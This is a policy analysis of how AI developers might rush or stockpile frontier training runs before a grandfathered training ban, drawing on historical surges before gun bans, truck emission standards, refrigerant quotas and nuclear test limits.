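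Progress in methods may also have sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from this data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown. The data come from one company and measure predictions of its own code, so the factor of seven can't be used directly in the formula for the last run. But it suggests that a threefold yearly gain from methods may be too low an estimate. If the gain were tenfold, the best run would last about three months, and a 12-month window would allow a run about 11 times the size of the one possible in 4.5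 months.

These findings suggest that the best time to stop experiments and put everything into the last run depends on the length of the window. A new method would probably arrive too late to help in a three-month window, but with 12 months, a developer would do better to keep experimenting for at least the first six, then move its chips to the last run.

### What developers could store for later

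Besides a model that is ready for release, a developer could benefit from having generated training data, or a large model that can produce it, when a ban takes effect. Developers use part of the research compute that Denain and Wu describe to generate such data, including worked solutions that one model writes for another to learn from. This data can be very useful to a developer that is behind. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Generating data is inference, so a ban on training alone wouldn't stop it, and developers would have little reason to rush to do it beforehand. They would have more reason to finish the large model that generates the data, because they couldn't train a better one once the ban began.

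Companies also keep their knowledge of training methods after a ban. If the law has a FLOP threshold, small experiments can lawfully wait, but experiments above the threshold must be run before the ban takes effect, when they compete with the last training run for chips. Their results could be useful for years. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a run of 10^25 operations two years into a ban would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^25 today.

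Developers could also stockpile unfinished models by training several base models and leaving the post-training for later, if the law allowed it. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer can stop a run, save its state and continue on different hardware. If the pause is temporary, a developer could therefore resume a run that missed the deadline. This makes even a late start more attractive, although the saved run would gradually become obsolete as methods improved.

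### What haste does to safety

Time spent on testing can reduce the time left for training. In the calculation above, if a model has to pass a month of tests before the deadline, its training run must end a month earlier and is about 20% smaller. In a three-month window, a month of tests shrinks the run by a third. This applies only if the cutoff depends on when the model is released, as it does in the EU's AI Act. If it depends on when training ends, the developer can test the finished model afterwards without losing the exemption, so a rush needn't shorten those tests.

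The evidence that deadlines shorten testing comes from product launches, since no developer has yet faced a legal deadline of this kind. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a planned launch date. OpenAI said that it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days for evaluations that had previously taken months. These are press accounts of one company, and faster tests aren't necessarily worse if software does more of the work. But OpenAI could have moved its own launch dates, and it could not move the cutoff date of a ban.

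Even with unchanged tests, researchers would have less time to learn how to make models safe. In Gan's model, each month of safety research lowers the danger at every later level of capability by about 8%, so reaching those levels two months early makes each of them about 19% more dangerous. The companies also spend less time at each dangerous level, which offsets part of the increase. When they use 95% of their compute to race instead of 50%, the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. The 75% is an assumption, and safety research keeps 5% of compute in both cases. A developer in a hurry might take some of that 5% too, and Gan assumes that safety researchers would learn half as fast without any dedicated compute.

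Unlike Gan's race, a rush before a ban would end on the date the ban takes effect. In Gan's model, a pause removes the danger of training stronger systems but not the danger of running existing ones, which declines only as safety research continues. If existing models were grandfathered, companies could keep running those they had trained in haste, so the danger from those models would be highest at the start of the ban.

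## Surges before gun bans

Researchers have measured how gun makers and buyers respond to a coming ban, which nobody can yet do for AI developers. Governments have repeatedly banned the sale of certain weapons while letting owners keep those they had. In the United States, official records cover much of what manufacturers made and, in some states, what dealers sold.

### The 1994 assault weapons ban

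In November 1993 the US Senate voted to ban certain semi-automatic guns, which reload themselves but fire only one shot per pull of the trigger. The House of Representatives agreed by two votes in May 1994, and President Clinton signed the ban on 13 September as part of a larger crime law. It covered named models such as the Colt AR-15 rifle, exact copies of them, and other semi-automatics with several military-style features, such as a flash suppressor and a folding stock. It also covered most magazines holding more than ten rounds. Guns and magazines made before 13 September were exempt, so their owners could still use and sell them. The ban had a ten-year limit and expired in 2004 (Vermont Legislative Research Service, *Bans on Assault Weapons and Large Capacity Magazines*, 2025).

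The law took effect on the day it was signed, which was also the cutoff date, so it gave manufacturers no grace period. However, the debate went on for about ten months after the Senate's vote, which gave them time to act before the signing.

*Impacts of the 1994 Assault Weapons Ban* (Roth and Koper, 1999) reports the results of an evaluation that Congress required. It uses national distributors' price lists from 1992 to 1996 to measure prices, and data from the federal firearms agency, the ATF, to measure production. It also tracks cheap Lorcin and Davis pistols, which the ban did not cover, to check whether the whole gun market was moving in the same direction.

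Manufacturers made an average of about 91,000 guns a year in five groups of assault weapons and their legal substitutes from 1989 to 1993, then about 204,000 in 1994. Over the same period, output of the Lorcin and Davis pistols fell by 35%. The extra 113,000 assault weapons equaled 15 months of normal production and added roughly 8% to the national stock of about 1.5 million when the ban began. The 1994 figure probably overstates the rush a little, since it can include modified, legal versions made in the last months of the year.

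Dealers and collectors expected the exempt guns to become valuable, and they bid up prices while Congress was still debating. AR-15s and similar rifles at least doubled in price in the year before the ban. SWD pistols rose by about 47%, while Lorcin and Davis prices hardly moved. Manufacturers responded by making more guns, and the extra supply pushed prices back down. AR-15 prices fell nearly to their 1992 level soon after the ban took effect, so a dealer who bought at the peak could have lost about half the money.

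Legal substitutes contributed to the fall. A manufacturer could make a banned rifle legal by removing its pistol grip and cutting a thumbhole in the stock, so buyers who wanted that type of rifle no longer had to pay extra for an old one.

*An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004) used a longer series of annual prices from a standard guide for gun traders and estimated yearly changes, adjusting for inflation and differences between models. Assault rifle prices rose by 16% from 1993 to 1994 and by another 13% in 1995, then returned to their old level in 1996. Assault pistol prices did not change significantly in any year. The increases look smaller than in the first study partly because annual averages smooth out a peak that lasted only months.

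The production figures in the 2004 evaluation separate the rush from the general growth in gun sales at the time:

| Type of gun | 1990–91 to 1993–94 | 1993–94 to 1996–97 | 1996–97 to 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-15-type rifles | +81% | −51% | +156% |
| Comparison rifles | +15% | +13% | −16% |
| Assault pistols | +69% | −80% | −35% |
| All handguns | +47% | −47% | −10% |

After the ban, the first and third rows count the modified, legal versions. The evidence for a rush is strongest for rifles, because output of the banned types grew more than five times as fast as that of the comparison group. The evidence for pistols is less clear because handgun production was booming anyway, although assault pistols peaked in 1994 and other handguns a year earlier. Koper and colleagues call these analyses largely descriptive and advise caution about causes. Still, the timing, the jump in prices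 and the contrast with unaffected guns fit pull-forward better than any rival explanation.

It was also the second such episode in five years. Roth and Koper report that imports of several assault rifles had surged in 1989, just before a federal import ban.

### Where the extra guns went

In the short run, criminals seem to have used assault weapons less, even though more were available at lower prices. Police requests to the ATF to trace assault weapons fell by 20%, from 4,077 in 1994 to 3,268 in 1995. Gun crime was falling generally, but Roth and Koper estimate that 9 to 10 percentage points of the drop came from criminals using other guns instead. Police choose which guns to trace, so these requests are a biased sample. But assault weapons also fell as a share of all the guns police recovered, by 29% in St. Louis and 24% in Boston.

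Roth and Koper's explanation is that speculators were holding the surplus. High prices before the ban drew guns towards dealers and collectors, who kept them afterwards. Assault weapons' share of reported thefts of semi-automatics fell by about 14%. Owners might have reported more thefts if the guns had been reaching criminals, either through theft or through illegal sales that dealers disguised as theft.

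Roth and Koper warned that the surplus might reach criminals later, once its owners gave up hope of a profit. The longer study found no lasting reversal. Assault weapons' share of gun crimes fell by 17% to 72% in six cities, mainly because criminals used fewer assault pistols. The data covered various parts of 1995 to 2003.

The country had about 25 million exempt large magazines in 1995, and importers brought in another 4.7 million by 2000, because the exemption covered any magazine made before the ban, wherever it was made. Criminals' use of guns with large magazines stayed level or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four cities studied. A rush had added to the stock of assault weapons, but the existing stock of magazines was so large that the exemption alone was enough to delay the ban's effect for years.

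The main lesson of *Impact of the 1994 Federal Assault Weapons Ban on Gun Markets* (Koper and Roth, 2002) is that expectations about gun laws can change supply and demand both before and after a law takes effect.

### Massachusetts, July 2016

Massachusetts has had its own assault weapons ban since 1998, with the same definitions as the federal one. The law banned "copies or duplicates" of the guns it named but didn't define the phrase, and manufacturers sold slightly altered AR-15s in the state for years. On the morning of 20 July 2016, the state's attorney general, Maura Healey, announced that the phrase covered any gun with substantially the same working parts as a banned model, or with a receiver (the frame that holds those parts) interchangeable with that of a banned model. The notice applied to new sales at once, and there had been no public debate beforehand.

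*Do Firearm Markets Comply with Firearm Restrictions?* (Balakrishna and Wilbur, 2021) measures the response using the state's records of 954,015 dealer sales between 2006 and April 2018. The records give a gun's make and model but don't identify assault weapons, so three research assistants independently classified the 98 best-selling rifle entries. A rifle counted as an assault rifle only if all three classified it as one.

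Balakrishna and Wilbur then estimated what gun sales would have been without the notice, using sales over the previous 28 days, the day of the week, the time of year and the number of gun licences recently issued. Licences are useful because they usually take 35 to 40 days to process, so people who received one in the first few weeks after the notice must have applied before it.

Over five days, dealers sold 1,349 more assault rifles than predicted, an increase of 560%, and most of the extra sales came on the first day. They also sold 1,001 more rifles of types the assistants had not classified, some of which were probably assault rifles too. Sales of rifles clearly outside the ban rose by just 37. A mass shooting in Orlando the month before had already pushed up gun sales. But when Balakrishna and Wilbur tested their model on the ten days before the notice, it underpredicted assault rifle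 sales by only about 9%.

During the next three weeks, dealers sold 211 fewer assault rifles than predicted, a fall of 58%. At that pace, lower sales would have taken about 19 weeks to cancel out the surge. (Balakrishna and Wilbur give 6.4 weeks, apparently because they treated the three-week shortfall as a weekly one.)

The rule already applied when buyers rushed to beat it, but they had a little warning because Healey's office had sent letters to gun dealers on the afternoon of 18 July. *Massachusetts* (2016), an Associated Press report reposted by the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, describes a customer queuing outside a shop in Woburn who had seen an email saying the shop couldn't sell the rifles "after today". The dealer was in effect giving buyers until the end of the day, which the notice did not do.

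The notice also gave people reasons to think that a quick purchase was safe. Healey's office said it would not apply the new reading to guns sold before 20 July, or to sales begun but not completed by then. It asked dealers for voluntary compliance, and Balakrishna and Wilbur found no sign of stepped-up enforcement. Dealers sold 64 to 66% fewer assault rifles in 2017 than in comparable earlier periods, but full compliance would have ended these sales entirely. Some of the recorded surge may also have come from later sales, since dealers entered the sale dates themselves and could have backdated sales to the day of the notice.

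Nearly all the buyers already owned guns. Only 2.5% of the surge in assault rifles went to people who were not already in the records, which makes sense because getting a licence takes more than a month. Most buyers were not traders either. About 60% of the rifles sold in those five days went to people who made only one purchase, although one person bought 27.

Wilbur advises regulators to plan the announcement of a restriction as carefully as the restriction itself (quoted in Clark 2022, *Many Firearm Buyers and Sellers do not Comply with Assault Weapons Bans*).

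### Other timetables

The federal machine gun ban of 1986 also took effect on the day it was signed, but Congress had discussed it in public first. In April, supporters of a bill to loosen gun laws forced it onto the House floor, and opponents attached an amendment banning civilians from acquiring new machine guns (WYSU, 2013). President Reagan signed the law on 19 May. The machine gun ban started immediately, although most of the law's provisions did not start until November, according to *An Open Letter to Licensees and Others Concerned* by Higgins (1986), then director of the ATF. Federal regulations still allow people to own and transfer machine guns that someone lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986 (eCFR).

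Manufacturers therefore had about five and a half weeks after the House adopted the amendment, instead of the more than seven months that a November start would have given them. Higgins wrote in July that staff were working overtime on a large backlog of applications to register and transfer restricted weapons, mostly machine guns. The backlog suggests a rush but doesn't prove one, because he didn't give the number of applications or explain the cause, and transfers of older guns remained legal after the cutoff.

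Prices then moved differently from those of 1994 because civilians could not buy a newly made substitute. The exempt stock therefore stayed scarce, and machine guns from before 1986 now sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

California had banned sales of magazines holding more than ten rounds since 2000. On 29 March 2019 a federal judge, Roger Benitez, ruled the ban unconstitutional and barred the state from enforcing it. On 4 April, at the state's request, he stayed his ruling from 5 p.m. the next day, but protected people who had bought magazines in the meantime. Gun groups and dealers estimated that Californians bought hundreds of thousands of magazines that week, and perhaps more than a million. There is no official count because California doesn't register magazines, but sellers needed very little time to move a small, cheap product that dealers in other states already had in stock.

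New Zealand's government tried to leave buyers no time to stock up before its 2019 ban on most semi-automatic weapons. Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced the ban on 21 March, six days after a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament did not pass it until April, but the government used an existing power to reclassify the guns from 3 p.m. on the day of the announcement. Buyers then needed a police permit, and Ardern said there was no point in applying for one. Owners later had to hand in the banned guns for compensation, so anyone who bought early had little to gain. People still had several days to buy guns before the announcement, knowing that the law would change, because Ardern had said so the day after the attack. New Zealand has no full record of those purchases because it did not register most rifles individually.

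In May 2022 Canada's government proposed to freeze handgun sales while letting existing owners keep their guns, and shops soon reported heavy demand. The freeze did not start until 21 October. Almost all handguns sold in Canada are imported, so the government restricted the supply sooner by announcing on 5 August that it would ban most imports from 19 August. Importers still had two weeks' notice, and the ban did not cover handguns already in Canadian shops.

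Oregon voters approved a permit requirement and a ban on large magazines in November 2022, but the law did not take effect immediately. Oregon State University's *Study finds a massive wave of gun purchases before and after Measure 114's passing in 2022* suggests that an immediate start, as in Massachusetts, might have led to a much smaller reaction. The Massachusetts figures only partly support this. The immediate start kept the surge there short, but while it lasted, dealers sold more than six times as many assault rifles as they otherwise would have.

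### From rifles to training runs

Gun makers in 1994 had much the same incentive that grandfathering would give AI developers, and they doubled their output in anticipation of a ban that passed the House by two votes. This is stronger evidence of a rush than the studies of coal and oil, because those studies found clear effects on prices but much weaker effects on quantities.

The 1994 ban also shows that speculators can misjudge the reward. If better methods soon produced comparable models below a ban's FLOP threshold, the owner of a pre-ban model would be like the AR-15 dealers. If the ban also stopped those models, the owner would be more like someone with a registered machine gun.

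The biggest difference is that buying a gun is much faster than training a frontier model. An AR-15 cost roughly $1,000 in 1993, and a licensed buyer could get one in an afternoon. A frontier training run takes months and can cost billions of dollars, so a surprise ban that took effect immediately should work better on AI developers than it did on gun buyers. Only developers with runs already under way could respond, much as only people with licences could in Massachusetts. But a few days would be enough to start a run, if the cutoff depended on the starting date, or to declare an unfinished model complete. Developers also keep their own training records, which they could backdate as easily as gun dealers could backdate theirs.

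The small number of developers makes a rush easier to monitor, but it also makes each developer's decisions more important. In 1994, several manufacturers together added about 8% to the stock of assault weapons. A single AI developer could produce a new frontier model in one training run and copy it onto as many chips as it could obtain, so the percentage increases in gun sales don't indicate how large an AI rush would be. The extra output would also come into use with little delay, because a developer earns money from a model by running it, whereas gun collectors could store a rifle and wait for its price to rise.

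## Surges before emission standards and product phase-outs

Heavy trucks are a better comparison to training runs than rifles are, because a truck costs well over $100,000 and usually takes two to six months to arrive from the factory. American emission standards for trucks apply only to new engines, so older trucks can stay on the road when a stricter standard takes effect. Unlike a ban, a standard still lets companies buy new trucks afterwards, but at a higher price.

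### Why truck fleets buy early

The trucking industry calls buying ahead of a standard a pre-buy. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, explain it with a model of the freight market. A company buys a truck if the profit it expects from running the truck at least covers the price:

∫₀ᵀ (P − C(t)) e^(−rt) dt ≥ M

Here P is what the truck earns in a year, C(t) is its yearly running cost at age t, T is its lifetime, r is the interest rate and M is the purchase price. If a standard raises M, companies buy fewer trucks until freight rates rise enough to cover the difference. Each extra dollar of price requires yearly earnings to rise by r/(1 − e^(−rT)). With an interest rate of 7% and a lifetime of 15 years, a truck that costs $10,000 more must earn about $1,080 more a year. Owners of trucks from before the standard can charge the higher rates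 too, although they never paid the extra $10,000.

Every company can see this windfall, so companies keep buying until the extra trucks lower current freight rates enough to cancel it. Sales should rise just before the effective date and then fall by the same number, since the early purchases replace later ones. Buying years ahead makes less sense, because the truck would spend more of its life earning the old rates. The temporary glut also makes the oldest trucks unprofitable, and their early retirement offsets some of the pollution from the trucks fleets bought early.

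### The 2007 truck standard

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finalised a standard for trucks from model year 2007 onwards. It cut the limit on soot by 90% and the limit on nitrogen oxides by more than 90%, with the nitrogen oxide cut phased in by 2010. The EPA expected the purchase price to rise by $3,230 at first, while manufacturers and industry analysts expected a rise of $7,000 to $10,000. Many fleets had no experience with the new technology and doubted its reliability.

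Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins studied monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest category, from 1991 to 2015. They found no suitable comparison group. Canada, for instance, had adopted the same standard at the same time, and car sales respond differently to the economy. They therefore predicted truck sales from economic output, the oil price, the calendar year and the month, and looked for unusual prediction errors around July 2007, when they considered the standard to have taken effect.

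Sales were about 4,450 trucks a month higher than predicted in the seven months before July and about 5,230 a month lower than predicted in the seven months after. The difference in size between the rise and the fall is not statistically significant. The roughly 31,000 early purchases equal a little over two months of average sales.

The estimated surge before the standard depends on the months chosen. It is about 2,250 trucks a month with a five-month period on each side of the standard, but about 7,380 with six months. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins attribute the difference to the oil price, which swung sharply at the time.

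The timing is also doubtful. Dealers sold about 87,300 Class 8 trucks in the first half of 2007, according to sales data that Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022) cite in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*. That is about 14,550 a month, barely above the average of 14,367 over the study period. Those months probably stand out partly because the method adjusts for each calendar year separately, so it compares them with the weak second half of 2007. The same adjustment would hide much of a surge that lasted throughout 2006.

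Trade reports from the time put the surge in 2006. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reported that many buyers had moved purchases from 2007 to 2006 and that dealers had stocked up on trucks with the old engines. Industry analysts estimated the pre-buy at about 55,000 trucks.

### Why another study found little effect

Freeman and colleagues work for ERM, a consulting firm. Three environmental groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council, the Sierra Club and the Union of Concerned Scientists, paid for their study. The study focused on employment because manufacturers had argued that emission standards lead to job losses, as factories hire workers for the surge and lay them off in the slump. It compared medium and heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, which the standard did not cover, and used January 2007 as the standard's start date.

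In the six months before January 2007, truck production was 65% higher than expected and sales were 38% higher, but neither fell significantly in the following six months. Factory employment didn't change significantly. Freeman and colleagues required both a rise and a subsequent fall as evidence of pull-forward, and found no firm evidence of a material effect.

Their own results for Class 8 trucks make that conclusion hard to accept. Sales were 45% higher than expected in 2006 and 23% lower in 2007, and both differences were statistically significant. Freeman and colleagues discount this pattern because the slump came only in the second half of 2007. They suggest that companies were cutting back ahead of the recession that began around the end of that year.

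Dealers' stocks could explain the delay. Sales figures count a truck when the customer receives it, so dealers could have kept selling trucks with the old engines well into 2007. The recession probably deepened the slump, and a comparison with cars can't rule this out, since households buy most cars and may cut back later than businesses do. But an approaching recession is a weaker explanation for the earlier rise in sales.

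Freeman and colleagues also point out that earlier estimates disagree widely. Two came from the consultancies NERA and ACT Research, and a third from EPA contractors.

| Estimate for the 2007 standard | Extra sales before | Lost sales after |
|---|---|---|
| NERA (Class 8) | 119,000 over 24 months | 183,000 over 24 months |
| ACT Research (Classes 6 to 8) | 147,000 over 21 months | Assumed equal to the rise |
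| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (Class 8) | 31,000 over 7 months | 37,000 over 7 months |
| EPA contractors (Class 8) | None found | 15,400 over 6 months |

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic* notes that industry paid for the two studies with the largest estimates. NERA's method was also crude, since it compared actual sales with a baseline that grew by 2% a year regardless of economic conditions. But the sponsors' interests don't explain every result, since Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins both worked for an environmental group, the Environmental Defense Fund, and still found a surge.

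Fleets probably bought tens of thousands of trucks early, mostly in 2006. Some later regretted it. Sturgess (2008) reports that Kevin Knight, who ran the large carrier Knight Transportation, called the 2006 pre-buy a disaster. His verdict fits the model's prediction that competition among early buyers eliminates their gains from buying early.

The early purchases seem to have done little lasting environmental harm. *A Retrospective Analysis of Heavy-Duty Vehicle Tailpipe Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Standards* (2025), a working paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, compares the EPA's forecasts with what had happened by 2022. It finds that sales shifts before 2007 had minimal effects on emissions in 2022, and that the EPA's biggest forecasting mistake was overestimating how quickly owners would scrap old trucks. Because 2022 is 15 years after the standard, the early purchases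 could still have affected emissions more at first.

### Standards without a clear surge

Other truck standards had weaker effects or none. Lam and Bausell (2007) found that US and Canadian factories built 20 to 23% more heavy trucks in the six months before October 2002, when a court settlement made most engine manufacturers meet the 2004 standard early. But Freeman and colleagues used cars and light trucks for comparison and found that heavy-truck sales were 21% lower than expected in those months. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no surge around the 1998, 2002 or 2010 standards as strong as the one for 2007, perhaps because these standards cost less and mostly relied on existing technology.

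Fleets had a reason to wait for trucks that met the 2014 standard. The standard targeted greenhouse gases, so the new trucks burned less fuel. According to an industry estimate in Heavy Duty Trucking, a truck driven 100,000 miles a year would save about 2,900 gallons annually and cost about $6,000 more. At $4 a gallon, the fuel savings would cover the higher price in just over six months.

### The surge that came late

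In December 2022 the EPA adopted a standard for 2027 that cut nitrogen oxides by nearly 90% and required manufacturers to extend emission warranties from 100,000 to 450,000 miles. ACT Research had already forecast a major pre-buy, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Is the Largest Truck Prebuy Ever on the Horizon?* (2022) reported. Analysts came to expect the standard to raise the price of a truck by $20,000 to $25,000, and many thought the largest pre-buy in history would begin in 2025.

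By July 2025, the prebuy of Class 8 trucks ahead of the 2027 emission standard had not begun. Kenny Vieth, ACT's president, gave several reasons in Power Progress' *Why the 2027 Class 8 prebuy is dead on arrival* (2025). Freight downturns typically last six to eight quarters, but this one was in its thirteenth, so fleets lacked the profits to pay for extra trucks. Tariffs were also raising prices and making the economy harder to predict. The Trump administration was rolling back emission rules, and Vieth saw no reason for a fleet to buy early if it expected the standard to disappear.

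Some fleets bought early anyway. *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the food carrier Foodliner began moving up its 2027 purchases around the start of 2023. Its vice president wanted other companies to deal with any faults in the new engines first.

Much of the doubt ended in late 2025, when the EPA decided not to delay the standard. Overdrive's *EPA won't delay 2027 NOx rule, but plans 'major changes'* reported that the agency still planned major changes. The industry expected it to drop or postpone the longer warranties. Vieth estimated that this would cut the extra cost per truck from about $25,000 to $8,000. Even so, orders in December 2025 were the highest in three years. FTR, another forecasting firm, credited clearer policy on tariffs and emissions, according to FleetOwner's *Class 8 orders end 2025 on three-year high* (2026).

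In the first eight months of 2026, fleets ordered 111% more Class 8 trucks than in the same months of 2025, a weak year. By the end of July, orders for the second half of 2026 exceeded what factories could build by about 35,000 trucks. FleetOwner's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (2026) reports that FTR considered the pre-buy effectively over by August, mainly because manufacturers had few production slots left.

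It is unclear how much of this was pull-forward, because freight rates had started to climb in late November 2025, just as the doubt was lifting. When orders reached about 47,000 in February, ACT pointed to ageing trucks, the coming standard and better freight rates. FTR gave more weight to the recovery in freight, according to CCJ's *EPA 2027 fears and freight rates fuel February Class 8 order surge* (2026). The 2026 figures count orders, which fleets can cancel, while the 2007 studies used completed sales.

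In July 2026 the EPA proposed a change that made buying early less valuable. The proposal would keep the limit on nitrogen oxides but temporarily let manufacturers keep selling engines that exceed it if they pay a penalty (DieselNet, *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines*, 2026). Analysts put the penalty at $6,000 to $7,000 per engine, compared with $8,000 to $12,000 for an engine that meets the standard. Fleets that wanted to avoid the new technology could then still buy the familiar engine after the deadline.

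The proposal was not final, and uncertainty now held back orders for 2027 trucks. Orders were weak in October, then jumped to a record 57,100 in November by ACT's count. Lockridge (2026) suggests in *Class 8 Truck Orders Roar Back in November* that some fleets had given up waiting for the final rule. Fleets are less likely to buy early when they doubt a rule will survive, but uncertainty about its details can also delay purchases they would make anyway.

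### Refrigerants and light bulbs

Refrigerant is easier to stockpile than trucks because the gas lasts for years in a sealed cylinder. In April 2014 the European Union adopted a regulation limiting the supply of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. From 1 January 2015, producers and importers needed a quota to put HFCs on the EU market. The total quota started at the average level from 2009 to 2012, fell to 93% of that level in 2016 and 63% in 2018, and was due to reach 21% by 2030.

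Gas that importers brought in during 2014 needed no quota, and their customers could use it years later. The European Environment Agency, which collects companies' reports, found that imports rose steeply that year to their highest level since reporting began in 2007, and it linked the peak to stockpiling before the quotas. Reporting rules also changed for 2014 to include some smaller importers, but those importers are unlikely to explain much of such a steep rise.

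The 2015 limit was no tighter than the average of the reference years, so importers were preparing for a shortage still some years away. Prices changed little until 2017, when some gases became several times more expensive as the large 2018 cut approached. The stockpile probably helped delay that increase.

The regulation measured quotas by warming effect, which made some gases much more valuable to store than others. A tonne of R-404A, a common supermarket refrigerant, used up about 2.7 times as much quota as a tonne of R-134a, a refrigerant used in car air conditioners.

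The regulation removed one possible reason to rush by basing established companies' quotas on their sales from 2009 to 2012, so importing more in 2014 could not earn them a larger share. If it had used 2014 sales, importers would have had an incentive to bring in gas even if they had no use for it.

The evidence on consumer bans is thinner. The EU stopped manufacturers and importers from supplying 100-watt incandescent bulbs from 1 September 2009, about six months after adopting the rule, but let shops sell their remaining stock. German retailers reported sharp increases in sales that summer. These reports were from individual chains and market researchers, so they don't measure how many bulbs people stored across the EU. Hoarding was easy, since a bulb that lasts 1,000 hours and burns for three hours a day needs replacing about once a year, and a ten-year supply for one lamp fits in a shoebox.

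### What sets the size of a surge

The main influences are the cost gap, how well the product keeps, spare production capacity, the length of notice and the credibility of the rule. For a buyer who would need the product eventually, a simple formula combines three of them:

months worth buying ahead = probability of the rule × cost gap ÷ monthly cost of holding the product

Suppose a truck costs $150,000 and the buyer pays 8% interest a year, so owning it a month early costs $1,000. If the standard will add $25,000 to the price but has only a 30% chance of surviving, buying up to 7.5 months early makes sense. If it will add $8,000 and has a 95% chance, buying up to 7.6 months early does. The greater certainty could help explain why fleets ordered more trucks after the projected price increase had fallen by two-thirds, although recovering freight rates also gave them the money to do so.

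The cost gap would be much larger for AI, because a developer under a ban can't train a frontier model at any price. Allowing new training runs for a fee would narrow the gap, much as the EPA's penalties do for engines, but it would weaken the ban.

A model costs almost nothing to store, but it becomes outdated while rivals can still train better ones. Developers would therefore gain most from training runs that finish just before the ban takes effect.

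Manufacturers' spare capacity limits how much buyers can purchase before a rule takes effect. Truck fleets ran out of places on production schedules in 2026, while gun makers doubled their output of assault weapons in 1994. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they can reassign chips much faster than they can build data centres.

Extra notice matters little once buyers have enough time to act. Fleets had about six years' notice of the 2007 standard, yet the surge appears to have come in roughly the last year before it took effect. Refrigerant importers needed only the months between the law's adoption and the first quotas to act. AI developers would need enough time to prepare and complete a training run.

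The more buyers stand to gain by acting before a rule takes effect, the less confident they need to be that it will. In the truck example, they gain at most $25,000, a sixth of the purchase price, so doubt about the standard could easily make waiting the better choice. AI developers have much more to gain, so even an unlikely ban could be enough to make them hurry.

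## Weapons programmes before treaty limits

Unlike truck fleets and gun buyers, governments that negotiate an arms limit write the rule themselves, so they can plan their last tests while they bargain over the starting date. Only a few governments are involved, and each can greatly change the total number of tests. An agreement between states to stop training frontier models would put the leading AI countries in the same position.

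### Nuclear testing before the 1958 moratorium

By the mid-1950s, fallout had turned much of the world's public against nuclear tests. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the Soviet Union completed a major test series in early 1958 and then announced that it would stop if the United States did too. In August, President Eisenhower offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped. The halt began on 31 October.

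The U.S. Department of Energy's official list, *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015), records 77 American tests in 1958, more than in the previous four years combined, and none in 1959 or 1960. Many of the 77 took place in the Pacific before Eisenhower offered to halt testing, so they can't have been a response to his offer, though a halt was already under discussion. But the United States carried out 37 of them, as Operation Hardtack II, in the last seven weeks before the halt. Many of these were very small, including experiments to check that a damaged warhead would not set off a nuclear explosion.

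The Soviet Union also tested heavily in 1958. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) counts 24 atmospheric tests at that Arctic site that year, up from two in 1957. Atmospheric testing there had begun only in September 1957, which explains part of the increase.

The halt in nuclear testing did not cover preparations. While it lasted, the Soviet Union built a test area at Novaya Zemlya for far larger explosions. It resumed testing at the end of August 1961 and within 60 days conducted 30 atmospheric tests, whose combined force exceeded that of all previous tests. A pause in AI training that let countries keep building data centres could end in a similar burst of training.

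Khalturin and colleagues also describe a rush to test before the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. They write that, because negotiations were under way, the Soviet Union put almost all its resources at Novaya Zemlya into finishing its atmospheric programme and stopped digging tunnels for underground tests. In 1962 it set off 35 atmospheric explosions there, totalling 132.7 megatons. The United States conducted 96 tests that year, its highest annual total. Each side was also responding to the other's tests, so the expected treaty can't account for the whole surge. But the decision to postpone the tunnels is hard to explain without it, since underground tests would remain legal.

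### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty on 3 July 1974. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive force of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments wanted an agreement for that summer's summit, and a high limit let them reach one quickly because it avoided a dispute over inspections. The limit took effect on 31 March 1976, so both countries had almost 21 months after signing to conduct larger tests.

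Official records don't allow an exact count of the tests above 150 kilotons in that window, because the American list gives most yields only as ranges, including one from 20 to 200 kilotons. The total number of American tests fell slightly, from 24 in 1973 to 22 in each of the next two years, but the tests near the deadline stand out for their size. The list refers to a "series of high-yield tests" in March 1976, the last month before the limit, for which officials added ranges of 200 to 500 and 500 to 1,000 kilotons.

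The Soviet Union conducted six tests at Novaya Zemlya during the window. Four of them were in 1975, up from the usual one or two a year. Khalturin and colleagues' figures for the southern part of the site imply that at least two of the six were of megaton size, several times the coming limit. Another, in August 1975, set off eight devices at once, more than any earlier underground test there. The Soviet Union had a second site in Kazakhstan, but most of the yields from its underground tests remain secret.

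Weapons designers had a last chance in this window to test a large warhead at full strength. A 1976 White House document, the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, explained that the treaty ruled out testing new or existing weapons beyond a fraction of a megaton. A result from before the deadline would therefore stay useful as long as the warhead was in service, much as the results of a large AI experiment could stay useful after a training ban.

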